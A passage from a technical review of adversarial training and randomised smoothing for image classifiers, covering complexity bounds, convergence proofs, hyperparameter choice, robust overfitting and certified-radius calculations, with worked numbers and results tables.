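A node's variables also affect the gates it feeds into, which adds an unwanted term to the node's gradient. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make n copies of the variables in each group and add a different correction to each copy. The corrections are evenly spaced over a range that grows in proportion to n, while the unwanted term grows no faster than log n. With enough copies, some of the corrections almost cancel the unwanted term.

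### An exponential bound without assumptions

PPAD-hardness limits computing time rather than queries, and it does so only if End-of-a-Line has no fast solution, as is believed. A method with unlimited computing power could read the circuit and solve the problem. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues prevented this by adding a gate whose behaviour a method can discover only by querying it. They also replaced F with a smooth function whose fixed points take exponentially many queries to find.

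If the required η shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/d, the number of queries grows exponentially with d in the worst case. This holds even for methods that are allowed unlimited computation between queries, and for methods that use second or higher derivatives. So no polynomial bound on the number of steps can hold for all smooth functions, regardless of what anyone proves about PPAD.

The result does not rule out a method that works at a fixed accuracy, such as one that needs about d^(1/η) queries. With η = 0.5, this would be d² queries. With η = 0.1 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it would be about 10²⁹, so such a method might not help much in practice.

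Later papers show that simple functions can be hard too. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proved at the same time that the quadratic problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD. The difficulty lies in computing a solution rather than in making enough queries, because the gradient of a quadratic function is linear and 2d + 1 well-chosen queries determine it.

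The problem can also be hard with very few variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved that even when each player controls only one number, any deterministic method needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√η on some function. If η becomes 100 times smaller, this minimum grows tenfold, so no deterministic method can achieve the log(1/η) growth of convex–concave problems.

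### Worst-case functions and trained networks

These theorems are about the hardest smooth functions, and none of them shows that a trained network's loss is one of those functions. A worst-case theorem therefore can't establish that computational hardness is a fundamental reason why adversarial systems are frustrating to train, though Bernasconi and Castiglioni present it as one and may be right. Some evidence suggests that trained networks are easier than the worst case. PGD tends to find peaks of similar height from different starting points, and the loss of an adversarially trained network is nearly linear within the budget.

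The functions in the query lower bound are also much larger than any real network. If the circuit has m nodes, each player has nm² variables, and the proof sets n to about 1.6 × 10⁶⁴ × m¹⁰. Even with m = 3, each player would have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ variables.

The exponential lower bound in the proof also grows very slowly at first. Tracking the sizes through the proof gives a bound of roughly 2 to the power d^(1/36), ignoring constants and polynomial factors. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so d^(1/36) is only about 1.4. The constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a better construction may reduce them. As it stands, the theorem rules out a polynomial bound that holds for all smooth functions, but a fast method may still exist for networks of the size people use.

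The goal of adversarial training isn't necessarily a stationary point either. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example f = (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1, where one player can always improve by moving. If x is a weight and y a perturbation, the best weight is 0.5, with a worst-case loss of 0.25. The attacker causes that loss by moving y to 0 or 1, but the designer could then lower f by moving x towards y, so the pair is not stationary. The exact stationary points are the pairs with x = y. These include x = y = 0, although the worst-case loss for x = 0 is 1.

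A designer who only wants weights with a low worst-case loss can therefore ignore stationary points. The problem is still hard in general, because ordinary non-convex minimisation is the special case in which y has no effect, and finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is also intractable.

### The worst perturbation of a ReLU network

When the weights are fixed, only the attacker's problem remains. Sinha and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A method that solved it in polynomial time for every network could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

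One of these problems is max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A small ReLU network can encode it. Each point i has an input xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every pair of points i and j joined by a line. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), one hidden layer with two units per line is enough.

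The sum is convex, so it reaches its highest value at a corner of the budget, where every input is −1 or 1. Each line between the two groups adds 2, and every other line adds 0, so the highest output is twice the size of the largest cut. Subtracting a threshold from the output turns the network into a classifier whose label changes only if the graph has a large enough cut.

PGD can get stuck on such a network even if the graph is tiny. For four points in a ring, the perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) gives the highest output, 8. At (1, 1, −1, −1) the output is only 4, but no small change within the budget raises it. An attacker could find the best perturbation by trying all 16 corners of the allowed region, but for an image with 784 pixels that region has about 10²³⁶ corners.

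Proofs can be much easier for particular networks. Mao and colleagues proved most MNIST test images safe even at a budget of 0.3, but only for networks trained to be easy to verify.

### The smoothness constant is hard to estimate

Formulas for the number of steps usually contain L, but finding its exact value means maximising the curvature of the loss over all inputs, which is itself a non-concave problem. A designer can instead calculate an upper limit from the layers, which tends to be far too high, or measure the curvature at sample inputs, which tends to give a value that is too low.

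To see how the upper limit grows, take again a network whose layers can each at most double a distance, and suppose that each layer's slope changes at a rate of at most 1. By the chain rule, the limit after k layers is

L_k = 2·L_(k−1) + 4^(k−1), starting from L₁ = 1

| Layers | Upper limit on L |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 496 |
| 10 | 523,776 |
| 20 | About 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

With the limit for 20 layers and a loss gradient of length 4, Sinha and colleagues' guarantee would cover only perturbations shorter than about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for the guarantee to be useful for images.

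The limit is loose because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the input in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so multiplying their limits gives 4, but together they leave the input unchanged. For ten such pairs, the limit is more than a million, although the network's output is still identical to its input.

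Measuring curvature at sample inputs can miss sharp bends. The function log(1 + e^(kx))/k is a smooth version of ReLU whose curvature is highest at x = 0, where it equals k/4. For k = 100, the curvature is 25 at x = 0 but only 0.0045 at x = 0.1. If every sample were at least 0.1 from the bend, the estimate of the maximum curvature would be more than 5,000 times too low, and a step count based on it would have no guarantee. A smaller k would lower the maximum curvature but make the function less like ReLU.

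### Proofs that need enormous networks

Making a network very wide can almost remove the non-convexity in the weights. In a wide layer, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output, and over such small changes the output is nearly linear in the weights. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this to prove that adversarial training converges, in the sense that the loss under the attack used in training comes within η of the lowest worst-case loss that any nearby weights could achieve.

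The required width is the larger of R⁹H¹⁶/η⁷ and d², each multiplied by an unspecified constant. Here H is the number of hidden layers that are trained, d is the number of input values, and R controls how far the weights may move from their starting values. For MNIST, d² is about 615,000. With R = 1, η = 0.1 and both constants set to 1, the first term is larger and gives these sizes:

| Trained hidden layers H | Units per layer | Weights per trained layer |
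|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

Halving η multiplies the width by 128, and doubling R multiplies it by 512. The designer can't simply keep R small, because there may be no robust network that close to the starting weights. Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network exists within some R, but their R generally grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They offer this result only as qualitative guidance.

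In the network with three trained layers, each layer may change by only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its initial length. If the change were spread evenly over the weights, single-precision arithmetic would round it away. The number of weight updates is reasonable, however, since it is proportional to R²H²/η², which is 900 in this example.

The theorem holds for any attack but guarantees a low loss only under the attack used in training, so it does not help the designer choose the number of attack steps. If a network were trained with a one-step attack, the theorem would guarantee a low loss under that attack even if PGD could fool the network on every image, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

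Robust networks seem to need some additional capacity. Capacity can be measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Gao and colleagues prove that a class able to fit any n examples robustly must have a VC dimension at least proportional to nd, whereas about n log n can be enough without perturbations. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, nd is about 47 million. This is much closer to the size of real networks than 10²⁹ weights per layer, so the enormous widths probably reflect the method of proof more than what adversarial training requires.

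## Can theory say how strongly and how long to train?

The number of attack steps determines how thoroughly adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation. The designer must also choose the maximum size of the training perturbations, how much weight to give them and when to stop training. The maximum size is the training budget, written b here to distinguish it from the attacker's budget ε. Theory is most informative about b in linear regression, where the inner maximisation has an exact solution.

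### The training budget in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as w·x, with one weight for each input. As with the linear classifier, shifting every input by up to b can move the prediction by b‖w‖₁, so the worst-case squared error is

average of ( |yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + b‖w‖₁ )²

For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the attack raises the error to 0.8 and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64. The formula is convex in w, so a standard solver can find the best weights without running an attack.

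Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that changing b affects the trained weights only within a certain range. If the model has more weights than examples, every b up to a lower threshold gives the same weights, which are those with the smallest ‖w‖₁ that fit the training data exactly. Above an upper threshold, all the weights are zero. A designer can compute both thresholds from the data. For example, if the training data are the inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with y = 1, any b up to 0.5 gives w = (0.5, 1, 0) and any b above 1 gives w = 0, so a search need only cover the values in between.

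Theory can also suggest a value for b, and the designer doesn't need to know how noisy the data are. Suppose that y = w*·x + u, where w* holds the true weights and u is noise. Lasso, a standard method, adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error. Its guarantee requires

λ > 3‖Xᵀu‖∞ / n

where n is the number of examples. To get ‖Xᵀu‖∞, multiply each example's noise by its value of one input, add up the products, and take the largest absolute sum over all the inputs. It measures how strongly the noise happens to line up with any single input. If the noise doubles, so does the required λ. For adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee under the condition

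b > 3‖Xᵀu‖∞ / ‖u‖₁

Doubling the noise now doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required b stays the same.

Suppose a single input takes the values 1, −1, 1 and 1, with noise of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The products of each value and its noise add up to 0.4, and the absolute values of the noise add up to 0.8, so λ must exceed 0.3 and b must exceed 1.5. With ten times as much noise, λ must exceed 3, but b still only has to exceed 1.5.

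Expanding the square in the worst-case error shows why. An example with error r has a worst-case loss of r² + 2b‖w‖₁|r| + b²‖w‖₁². The middle term acts as a Lasso penalty with weight 2b times the average |r|. Noisier data leave larger errors, so the penalty grows automatically.

For Gaussian noise, the condition holds with high probability if b is proportional to √(log p / n) times the largest input value, where p is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, the constants in the proof give b ≈ 0.19 for a probability of at least 96%. Four times as many examples would roughly halve b.

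In practice, the factor of 3 was too conservative. On a set of wheat genomes, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with 0.5 and used simulated noise in place of the unknown u. The model then predicted about as well as Lasso with a λ chosen by a full search. But they found 0.5 by trial, so they still had to tune a constant even though the theorem provided a scaling rule.

The guarantee is also about predictions on unperturbed inputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the test inputs, the best b did not always equal the attacker's budget.

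### Exact trade-off curves

A designer who expects attacks needs to know how much clean accuracy a given gain in robustness costs. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate this exactly for independent Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 attack. If the noise has variance ν², the prediction error is Gaussian with variance s² = ν² + ‖w − w*‖². An attacker with budget ε adds ε‖w‖ to its absolute value, so the two expected squared errors are

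clean: s²
under attack: s² + 2√(2/π)·s·ε‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The best compromises all multiply the true weights by a factor k between 0 and 1. With ‖w*‖ = 1, ν = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Factor k | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the weights to 80% of their original size achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in error under attack and raises the clean error by only 4%. Shrinking them below 52% raises both errors.

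These curves depend on the noise. If ν is 2 instead of 1, the factor that minimises the error under attack falls from 0.52 to 0.12, so a designer who misjudged the noise by a factor of two would choose very different weights.

The table assumes that the true weights are known. For a model trained on limited data, Javanmard and colleagues reduce the calculation to an optimisation over five numbers, which gives both errors for any b without training a model. The result becomes exact as the numbers of examples and weights grow together, and it closely matched simulations with 1,000 weights. As the number of examples per weight grows, adversarial training with a suitable b can reach any point on the best trade-off curve.

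The amount of data also affects whether adversarial training helps on clean inputs. With fewer examples than weights, small and moderate values of b reduce the clean error. With ten examples per weight, the clean-error curve is almost flat at b = 0 and then rises. A designer can read the best b off these curves only if they know the noise, the size of the true weights and the distribution of the inputs. None of these curves applies directly to image classifiers.

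### The weight on robustness

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, comes from a theorem about classifiers in general. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. If an attacker can make the classifier err on an input, the classifier either gets that input wrong already, or gets it right but has a decision boundary within ε of it. No input can be in both groups, so

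robust error = natural error + boundary error

Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error suggests how much weight to give the boundary error. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, the expected error is (1 − q) × natural error + q × robust error, which equals natural error + q × boundary error. The ideal weight is therefore q, which depends on the application, so no theorem can determine it.

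Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has zero natural error, but an attacker can always fool it by pushing an input into the next stripe. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The first classifier is better if q is below one half, and the second if q is above one half.

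Training can't minimise these errors directly, because they count mistakes and have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each with a smoother quantity. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a loss that falls as its argument grows, with φ(0) at least 1. Their bound replaces the boundary error with the average of

max over x′ within ε of x of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ )

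If the boundary is within reach, some x′ has a score of zero, so this term is at least φ(0), which is at least 1. Otherwise the term is at least zero. In both cases, it is at least as large as the boundary error. Since zero divided by any positive λ is still zero, the bound holds for every positive λ and can't be used to choose one.

The λ that gives the tightest bound depends on the network, because a small λ overcounts images that an attack can fool and a large λ overcounts safe images. For example, take the hinge loss φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t) and an image with f(x) = 2. If the worst perturbation lowers the score to 0.5, the image is safe and its true contribution is 0. The bound counts it as 0 when λ = 1 but as 0.8 when λ = 5. If the worst score is −0.5 instead, the true contribution is 1, and the bound counts it as 2 when λ = 1 but as 1.2 when λ = 5.

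In training, TRADES minimises the ordinary loss plus 1/λ times the difference between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues leave out a function that the theorem applies to the ordinary loss. They rely on λ to make up for this, to tighten the approximation of the boundary error and to balance the two errors, so knowing q is not enough to set λ.

On a network that tells the digit 1 from the digit 3, the bound exceeded the measured robust error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points for four values of λ between 2 and 5. The robust error itself was only 0.6 to 0.7%, so the bound was about twice as high. The bound was tightest at λ = 5, where accuracy under attack was lowest. But accuracy differed by only about two test images across the four values, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

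Zhang and colleagues then chose 1/λ by experiment. On CIFAR-10, they measured these accuracies with a small network:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

They describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, and every weight from 1 to 5 gives a usable network. But the choice still matters, because raising the weight from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by 1.0. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

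For their main tests, they trained a larger network with weights of 1 and 6. With a weight of 1, the natural error was 11.4% and the boundary error found by PGD was 39.5%. With a weight of 6, these errors were 15.1% and 28.3%. The network trained with a weight of 6 therefore has the lower expected error if an attacker perturbs more than about a third of the inputs. A designer can use this comparison to choose between the two networks, but only after both have been trained.

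### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained image classifiers can get much worse on new images as training continues, even while they still improve on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. Ordinary classifiers usually improve with longer training, or at least get no worse. Unlike the collapse of one-step training, robust overfitting also affects networks trained with many attack steps. The table gives accuracy under PGD on test images, at the best point in training and at the end.

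| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best point to stop came shortly after the schedule first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules also led to overfitting, and their best accuracy was lower. The best stopping time therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule, and a designer who changes either has to retune the other.

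Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of training, accuracy under attack fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% under the attack used in the original TRADES test, compared with the 56.6% reported there for TRADES. The TRADES penalty probably does help a little, since TRADES led when Pang and colleagues tested both methods with equal weight decay.

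Rice and colleagues chose these best points using the test images, which slightly inflates the results. To avoid this, they also set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. That version reached 53.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images themselves.

Tuning the training length therefore takes unusually little compute. One run produces a candidate model after every epoch, whereas each new value of λ requires another run. Testing 1,000 images with the same attack takes about 2% as long as training on the other 49,000.

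Rice and colleagues tuned penalties on the weights and two methods that alter the training images, but none on its own beat early stopping. Adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels and stopping early raised accuracy to 59.8%. Larger networks also did better, but they still overfitted.

### Why stability bounds give no stopping time

A theory of when to stop training has to explain why accuracy on new images falls behind accuracy on the training images. One approach uses uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any input can change if one training example is replaced. If the change is always small, the network can't depend much on individual examples, and its average loss on new data must be close to its training loss.

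For ordinary training, the bound comes from comparing two copies of a model whose training sets differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and the learning rate is small enough, an update on the same example can't move the copies further apart. With n examples, the copies train on different ones in 1/n of the updates on average. If the loss gradient has length at most G, each of those updates adds at most 2G times the learning rate to the distance between them. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all updates, the expected distance is at most 2GS/n and the expected gap in loss is at most 2G²S/n, both of which shrink with more data.

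Adversarial training breaks the first step of this argument. A tiny difference in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the two copies may train on different perturbed versions of the same image. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that this can separate the copies by up to 2Mε times the learning rate at every update. Here M limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input changes, and ε is the training budget. Adding the two effects gives

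gap ≤ 2G·(Mε + G/n)·S

The bound therefore grows with the learning rate and the number of updates, and more data does not remove the Mε term. With G = M = 1, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, Mε is about 1,600 times as large as G/n.

Earlier bounds did not include this dependence on ε. According to Xiao and colleagues, Xing and colleagues (2021) used a bound for non-smooth losses that grows with the learning rate times (√T + T/n), where T is the number of updates. This bound is the same for a tiny budget as for 16/255, although larger budgets make overfitting worse in practice. Another earlier bound lacks the extra term because it assumes that the inner problem is strongly concave, as it is with the large penalty of Sinha and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far apart the copies can drift, which grows with ε√T, so the dependence on ε isn't just an artefact of a loose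 proof.

Their bound supports early stopping, since fewer updates mean a smaller S. It can even produce a stopping time if one adds the error left by stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, this is at most D²/S plus a term that doesn't depend on S, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The sum is smallest when

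S = D / √( 2G·(Mε + G/n) )

With the same numbers, S is about 4D. With a batch size of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so S grows by 39 per epoch at a learning rate of 0.1. Training should then stop after about one epoch if D = 10, or ten epochs if D = 100.

This rule isn't usable. D is unknown before training, and G and M are as hard to calculate for a deep network as the smoothness constant L. Even at the best S with D = 10, the bound on the total excess loss is about 5, more than twice the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes at random. The S that minimises such a loose bound may be far from the S that minimises the true error. The loss of a neural network also isn't convex in the weights.

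The bound is also a poor guide to the best epoch. It rises fastest while the learning rate is high and slows down when the rate falls, but Rice and colleagues saw overfitting begin shortly after the rate first fell. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only limits how large the gap can be.

Later papers try to improve on this approach. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability ignores the distribution of the data, so an easy dataset gets the same bound as a hard one. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) looks for more stable training methods, and notes that the bounds for several variants of gradient descent also have an extra term when the loss is non-smooth.

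### Early stopping with an ideal attacker

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove a more encouraging result, that adversarial training of shallow networks with early stopping can reach the lowest possible error on attacked test data, for general data distributions and perturbation sets. Unlike the convergence proofs that cover only the training loss, theirs covers new data.

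The proof assumes an ideal attacker who finds the worst perturbation at every update, which PGD can't guarantee. The analysis also applies only while the weights stay near their starting values, the same regime in which the proof by Gao and colleagues required infeasibly wide networks. The theorem is good evidence that early stopping is sound in principle, but a designer with a deep network and a ten-step attack would still need validation images to choose the epoch at which to stop.

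### Adjusting a setting during training

A rule can also adjust a setting during training, based on measurements taken along the way. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) does this for weight decay. Weight decay had a large effect on robustness in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, but the influence of a fixed value varies during training. This is because the pull towards zero is proportional to the size of the weights, while the pull from the training data is proportional to the gradient of the loss, and both sizes change.

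Adaptive weight decay keeps the ratio of the two pulls constant:

weight decay = R × (length of the gradient) / (length of the weights)

With R = 0.02, a gradient of length 1 and weights of length 50, the weight decay is 0.0004. If the gradient later shrinks to length 0.5 and the weights stay the same length, the weight decay falls to 0.0002.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that this improved robustness by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 over the best fixed weight decay they found. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%. They also found the method less sensitive to the learning rate, which should make the two settings easier to tune separately. The designer still has to find R by trial, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had to find the factor of 0.5 in their rule for b.

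## How much noise should randomised smoothing add?

The designer of a randomised-smoothing defence must choose the noise level σ, the number n of noisy copies that vote on the label, and the probability α of a wrong certificate. Theory settles more here than in adversarial training, because one formula connects all three settings to the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved the formula for any network, so it requires neither a smoothness constant nor a convex loss. It applies only to numerical inputs such as pixels, so it does not cover the text prompts that some later defences smooth by altering characters.

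### The certificate

Suppose that there are two classes, and that at least a share p of all possible noisy copies of an input get the same label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

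With more than two classes, the theorem also uses an upper limit q on the runner-up's share, and R becomes (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, R is 0.77σ. Cohen and colleagues instead set q to 1 − p, which gives the two-class formula and reduces R to 0.25σ in this example. They found that most votes against the winner usually go to a single runner-up, so the simpler formula tends to make R only slightly smaller.

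The defender estimates p from samples in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the label's true share, using a method that overestimates the share with probability at most α.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

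The second step needs new copies because a label can win the first count partly by luck. Using the same copies to pick the label and estimate its share would make the estimate too high on average.

### Why the formula holds

The noisy copies of an input x form a Gaussian cloud around it. The copies of a perturbed input x + δ form the same cloud, shifted by δ. The defender knows only that at least a share p of the first cloud gets label A, and must show that more than half of the second cloud does too.

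The proof finds the worst network that fits this knowledge. That network gives label A to a region containing a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this region consists of the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side away from x + δ.

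For a share p of the first cloud to lie behind the boundary, its distance from x must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The shift brings the second cloud's centre closer to the boundary by the length of δ, so label A's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

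A network with this flat boundary could exist, so no one can prove a larger radius from the share p alone. The actual smoothed classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that takes a single number and returns one label between −t and t and another label everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.613, the second label wins the majority vote at every input, so no perturbation can change the result, but the certified radius at zero is only 0.1.

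### How many samples?

Once the designer has chosen α, n follows from the radius required. Suppose that all n copies get the same label. If the label's true share were below α^(1/n), this would happen with probability less than α, so the lower limit is p = α^(1/n). Putting this into the formula for the radius and solving for n gives

n = log α / log Φ(r/σ)

where r is the required radius. For r = 1 and α = 0.001, the designer needs about 218,000 samples at σ = 0.25, but only 301 at σ = 0.5 and 40 at σ = 1. The difference is so large because a radius of 1 is four standard deviations of the noise at σ = 0.25 and two at σ = 0.5.

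The same calculation gives the largest radius that a number of samples can certify:

| Samples n | Largest certifiable radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.25, nobody can certify a radius above 0.95, however good the network is. A million samples would raise this limit by 14%, but certifying one ImageNet photograph would then take about 18 minutes instead of 110 seconds.

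Extra samples help even less when some of the copies disagree. If 99% of them get the winning label, the certified radius is about 2.21σ with 10,000 samples and 2.29σ with 100,000, and it cannot exceed 2.33σ however many samples are used. The formula for n therefore gives only a minimum, and for many images no number of samples is enough.

With 100,000 unanimous samples, lowering the risk α from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.91σ to 3.74σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little with α.

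Since α applies to each certificate separately, a designer who certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should expect up to ten wrong certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, and the correction implies, with 99.9% confidence, that the smoothed classifier is correct and robust at that radius on at least 48% of those photographs. The correction doesn't cover the sampling error from using only 500 photographs, which has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

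### When the classifier abstains

Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer samples. The defender classifies n copies and compares the counts of the two most common labels. If a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, the classifier returns the more common label. Otherwise it abstains. When 100 copies divide between two labels and α is 0.001, the more common label needs at least 67 of them.

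Cohen and colleagues measured how often a smoothed classifier abstains on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier got 65% of images right, got 23% wrong and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it got 69% right, got 30% wrong and abstained on 1%. Most of the extra answers were wrong, so a designer can use 100 copies and lose little accuracy.

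An attacker can cause abstentions even within the certified radius. A perturbation just short of R cannot change the true winner, but it can bring the winner's share so close to one half that the test fails. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. By the formula from the proof, the winner's share stays above a chosen level s for perturbations up to

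σ·( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(s) )

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the ordinary radius is 1.16, but the share is guaranteed to stay above 75% only up to a radius of 0.83. At 75%, a classifier that uses 100 copies abstains about 3% of the time. A designer whose system cannot tolerate frequent abstentions should use the smaller radius.

### Why σ still needs tuning

In the formula R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), adding noise raises σ but usually lowers p. For a linear classifier, the two effects cancel exactly. If an input is at distance m from the boundary, the share of correctly labelled copies is Φ(m/σ), so R = σ·(m/σ) = m for every σ. The choice of σ then matters only because the number of samples is limited.

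For a non-linear classifier, σ can matter a great deal. Suppose that a classifier of a single number returns label A between −1 and 1 and label B elsewhere, and that the input is 0. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, a typical run certifies these radii:

| Noise level σ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | None (abstains) |

At σ = 0.1, all the copies agree and the number of samples limits the radius. At σ = 1, about a third of the copies fall outside the interval, and at σ = 1.5 more than half do. The theorem holds in every row, but choosing the best row requires knowing where the boundaries are.

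For a deep network, the designer can find p at a given σ only by training the network and measuring p. Gaussian noise on an input of d numbers has a length of about σ√d. For a 224-by-224 colour image and σ = 0.5, this is 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. There is therefore no reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify the noisy ones correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ on images with that much noise, so each new value required another training run.

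Newer systems get better results with the same theorem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a 2023 design in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one network. The design resembles diffusion purification, but the majority vote adds a certificate. In each cell of the table, the first number is the certified accuracy Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, and the second is the newer result.

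| Dataset and σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 77% → 87% | 42% → 57% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 66% → 73% | 43% → 49% | 22% → 29% | 8% → 11% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 47% → 48% | 34% → 32% | 22% → 19% | 14% → 10% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 57% → 74% | 46% → 64% | 37% → 52% | 29% → 35% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 44% → 56% | 38% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 26% → 29% |

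The newer results use 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, which slightly reduces the certified radii. The improvement is large on ImageNet, where the newer system has 857 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the newer system improves results at the two lower noise levels but not at σ = 1.

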